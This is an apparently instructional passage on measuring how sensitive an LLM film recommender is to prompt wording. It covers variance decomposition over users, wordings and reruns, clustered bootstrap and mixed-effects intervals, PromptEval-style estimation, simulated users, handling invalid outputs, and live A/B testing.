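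The agreement rate between two checkers can be misleading because they sometimes agree by chance. If each approves 90% of paraphrases at random, they agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. With 91% agreement, kappa is only (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

A model's behaviour cannot replace this check. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases for each of about 53,000 questions. Models gave more distinct answers as the number of paraphrases grew, which the researchers took as a sign that the paraphrases were good. But faulty paraphrases would have had the same effect, and the researchers acknowledge that manual checks are still needed.

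One faulty wording can account for most of the variance in a score. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, tested models on MMLU with four wordings, and accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%. The terms involving wording made up 2.7% of the variance of the average score. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many answers were cut off as a result. Scoring those answers as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70%. The wordings of a film request should therefore all require the same output format and number of films.

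### Simulated users

Recruiting people from a group new to the service takes time, so a developer may want to simulate them with a language model. Simulated users can write requests, browse lists and rate what they see, but they may not behave like the people they represent.

*A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated users with two kinds of trait: their tastes and how long they browse. Raising only the browsing trait made the users interact with items that did not match their tastes. Their satisfaction scores also rose with the number of pages they viewed. A recommender could therefore score well because its simulated users were more active.

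The best check is to compare simulated behaviour with real behaviour. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) did this with 55 real A/B tests of food recommendations, in which a service randomly assigned people to different versions. It found that simulated users matched people more closely when the model received a realistic daily context for each user. A new population, though, has no past tests to compare with.

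The wording of a simulated user's own prompt can also affect the result. In *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2024) used a version of GPT-4 to judge whether documents were relevant to a search. It was as accurate as human labellers, but its accuracy varied unpredictably when they paraphrased the judging prompt. They recommend choosing the prompt by comparing its output with careful feedback from real searchers. In the film test, simulated users can help find crashes and unreadable outputs, but the hit rate should come from real older users.

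### How many users, wordings and runs

The score for one user, one wording and one run can be divided into five parts:

score = mean + user + wording + user-by-wording + rerun error

The user term is high for people whose choices are easy to predict. The wording term is high for prompts that work better for everybody, and the user-by-wording term covers prompts that suit some users more than others. Rerun error is what changes when the same prompt runs again. If these terms are independent, the variance of the average over n users, k wordings and r runs is:

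variance = U²/n + W²/k + I²/(nk) + E²/(nkr)

U, W, I and E are the standard deviations of the user, wording, user-by-wording and rerun terms. The standard error is the square root of the variance.

Suppose W is 1 percentage point. With one wording, W²/k is 1, so the standard error is at least 1 point however many users take part. With ten wordings, W²/k is 0.1, and the minimum falls to √0.1 ≈ 0.32 points.

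The other terms matter too. A score of 100 for a hit and 0 for a miss varies widely between users, so plausible values for a hit rate near 40% are U = 40, I = 14 and E = 24. With W = 1, the standard errors are:

| Design | Lists needed | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 users, one wording | 500 | 2.40 |
| 5,000 users, one wording | 5,000 | 1.21 |
| 50,000 users, one wording | 50,000 | 1.02 |
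| 5,000 users, one wording, ten runs each | 50,000 | 1.17 |
| 5,000 users, ten wordings each | 50,000 | 0.66 |
| 5,000 users, one of ten wordings each | 5,000 | 0.76 |

The last design needs no more lists than the second but has a much smaller standard error, because it spreads the ten wordings evenly over the users. However, it cannot show whether a particular user's list depends on the wording. A sensible compromise is to give most users one wording and a smaller group all ten wordings twice.

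W counts as error when someone claims that the score with one template holds for other wordings. It is not error for a service that will always use one template and whose users never type anything, because the score with that template is then the right answer.

Ignoring variation between prompt wordings and judging models can make a large test misleading. In a simulation with data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers, Messing calculated 95% confidence intervals from one wording and one judging model. With 2,000 comparisons, the intervals contained the average over all the wordings and judges only 78% of the time, instead of 95%, because more data narrowed them around the result for a single set-up.

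The values of U, W, I and E differ between tasks, as the small effect of wording on MMLU shows, so they are worth estimating in a pilot. For the film service, a pilot with 100 users, five wordings and two runs would need 1,000 lists.

### Confidence intervals for repeated measurements

Basic formulas for a confidence interval treat each list as a separate piece of evidence. But the film service's 20,000 lists come from only 1,000 users and ten wordings. A clustered bootstrap takes this into account:

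1. Draw 500 users from each group at random, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Draw ten wordings in the same way.
3. Recalculate the result from the lists for the chosen users and wordings.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Jack and colleagues used a version of this for their shopping questions, drawing whole groups of related prompts.

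A mixed-effects model can instead estimate the parts of the score directly. It treats users and wordings as random samples from larger populations, and estimates the effects of age group and new wordings as fixed quantities. Kishore gives code for fitting such models with lme4, a free package for the statistics program R. A logistic version suits hits and misses. For the film test, the model also needs a term that lets each wording have a different effect in each age group, or the interval for the interaction will be too narrow.

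Kusano and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to their recommendation prompts, but without a term for prompts that work differently on different LLMs. In the fitted model, the prompt with prescribed steps was significantly better than the simple one across LLMs, but the paper's own figures show that it lowered accuracy by 0.3% on average over the five LLMs. Fitted models are therefore worth checking against plain averages.

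Neither method gives a precise estimate from only a few wordings. In Kishore's example, which uses simulated data, the estimated variance for four wordings was 0.053, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.016 to 0.996. Even with ten wordings and no other noise, an estimated W of 1 point is compatible with true values from about 0.7 to 1.8.

### Estimating many wordings from few runs

Testing 100 wordings on every user would be expensive, but it is possible to test a small part of the grid and estimate the rest. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, propose a method called PromptEval. In its simplest form, the probability of a correct answer is:

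P(correct) = σ(θ − β)

Here θ measures how well a wording works, β how hard a question is, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For a recommender, each user would take the place of a question. A wording with θ = 0.5 and a user with β = 1 give a hit probability of 38%.

The method picks pairs of wordings and questions so that each wording, and each question, appears about equally often. It estimates θ and β from those results, fills in the missing pairs, and calculates a score for every wording. On MMLU, Polo and colleagues estimated the spread of scores over 100 templates by running 2% of the grid, about as many runs as two templates would normally need. They suggest the 5% quantile, which only one wording in 20 scores below, as a measure for people who are not skilled at writing prompts.

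The simple model assumes that a better wording is better for everyone, so it cannot measure the user-by-wording interaction and could miss wordings that fail only for older users. A service could fit the model separately for each age group to look for such failures. The model also estimates only whether answers are right or wrong, so measuring how much the lists change still requires a crossed sample.

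### Comparing two recommenders

A developer may care more about which of two recommenders is better than about their exact hit rates. General language benchmarks give mixed evidence on whether rewording prompts changes the results of such comparisons.

Lunardi and colleagues tested 34 models, now old, on six benchmarks. Most models scored lower when the questions were paraphrased. On MMLU, 28 did worse, one did better and five were about the same. But their ranking hardly changed, with a Kendall's tau above 0.9 on every benchmark.

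Mizrahi and colleagues found much larger changes in rank. On 15 of 25 tasks, the models ranked in mostly opposite orders under at least one pair of wordings. On one task, the model T0pp came first with one wording and ninth with another. These are extreme cases, chosen from thousands of pairs of wordings per task, and each wording was tested on only 100 questions, so chance played a part. But on ten of the tasks, the rankings also agreed only weakly across all the wordings.

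Lunardi and colleagues reworded each question separately, so gains on some questions could cancel losses on others, whereas Mizrahi and colleagues reworded the instruction that all questions shared, so the effect of the rewording did not average out across questions. Lunardi and colleagues' models also ranged from 24% to 87% in average accuracy, so most of them were unlikely to swap ranks.

A recommender uses the same template for many users, so comparing two similar recommenders on one template is risky. *Ask Which, Not How Good* gives the smallest difference a test can detect as 1.96 × √(2s²), where s² is the error variance that affects comparisons. If each recommender's score varies independently across wordings with a standard deviation of 1 point, a test with one wording can only detect differences of about 2.8 points or more, even with unlimited users. Using ten wordings lowers that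 threshold to about 0.9 points.

### Counting invalid outputs

Some outputs contain no usable list, and the hit rate is correct only if these count as misses. Suppose that 1,000 users send a clean request, all receive a list, and 400 get a hit. With typing errors in the request, only 900 receive a list and 378 get a hit. Excluding the 100 users without a list makes the hit rate rise from 40% to 42%, although 22 fewer users found their film. Counting them as misses gives 37.8%.

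Kusano and colleagues' results for the small model phi-4 show how much this choice can matter. The model failed to produce a valid ranking for 50.9% of users when the prompt told it to plan before ranking, compared with 16.6% for the simple prompt. With random rankings (average NDCG@3 of 0.21) in place of the failures, the planning prompt scored 0.402 overall and the simple prompt scored 0.417. The users with a valid ranking must therefore have averaged about 0.60 with the planning prompt and 0.46 with the simple one. Dropping the failures would have led a study to recommend the planning prompt, even though it failed for half of the users.

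Those two averages also cover different people. Most of phi-4's failures came from prompts that exceeded its length limit, so users with long histories or long item descriptions were more likely to be excluded. Kishore found that deleting 3% of ratings at random barely affected the variance estimates, but recommender failures are rarely random.

Excluding failed requests can also distort the rerun baseline. For DeepSeek, Lacalamita left out 30 of the 200 film requests because they failed in at least two of ten runs, so the average similarity of 0.93 between reruns describes only the more reliable requests. Many of DeepSeek's failures were lists that a person could read but the strict parser rejected, so it helps to count refusals, short lists and parsing errors separately. If the service retries after a failure, the test should allow the same number of retries for every wording and report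 how many it used.

### What to report

A full report for the film test would contain:

| Result | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Average accuracy | HR@10 over all users, wordings and runs, with invalid outputs as misses |
| Worst wording | The lowest average for any wording, in each group |
| Worst group | The lowest average for any group, with its number of users |
| Excess over the rerun baseline | Rerun similarity minus paraphrase similarity, in each group |
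| Responsiveness | Similarity between different users' lists, compared with similarity within users |
| Invalid outputs | The share for each wording and group, by type of failure |

Each figure needs a confidence interval. The report should also list the wordings, the model version, the dates, the decoding settings and the number of runs.

The lowest-scoring wording will look worse than it is, because its low score is partly due to chance. With the values assumed earlier, 500 users and two runs, each wording's average has a standard error of about 1 point relative to the others. The lowest of ten equally good wordings would appear about 1.5 points below the average. Testing the lowest-scoring wording again on new users removes this bias. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the same precaution for the best wording, which matters to a developer who plans to choose one template and keep it.

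Stable results can still be wrong in a consistent way. Kishore built a preference for long answers into the simulated ratings, and none of the measures of reliability or agreement with human raters detected it. A recommender that favours famous films however the prompt is worded would look equally reliable, so the evaluation should also compare the popularity of its recommendations with that of the films people chose.

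### What only a live experiment can establish

Past records cannot show whether someone would have enjoyed an unfamiliar recommendation, or would have given up after a poor list. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025) describes a persistent mismatch between accuracy on such records and outcomes measured in randomized experiments, such as clicks, revenue and how long users stay. It also concludes that evaluation by language models complements the standard methods but does not replace them.

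To test a more robust recommender, the service could randomly assign users to the old or the new version and compare how many films they finish and how often they return. Users type their own requests, so the result reflects the mix of wordings they use in practice. The service should again report results for older users separately.

The service can measure the effect of wording by randomly replacing some requests, before they reach the model, with paraphrases checked to have the same meaning. If users whose requests were paraphrased finish fewer films than users whose requests were unchanged, the wording caused the difference. Comparing people who write differently does not isolate this effect, because they may also have different tastes.

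Live experiments need many users to detect small effects. If 20% of recommendations lead to a finished film, detecting a change of one percentage point with 80% probability takes about 25,000 users in each version, with one recommendation per user. A live experiment also cannot show the same person two lists at once without one influencing the response to the other. Separating the effect of wording from random variation in an individual user's list therefore still requires repeated runs on recorded histories.
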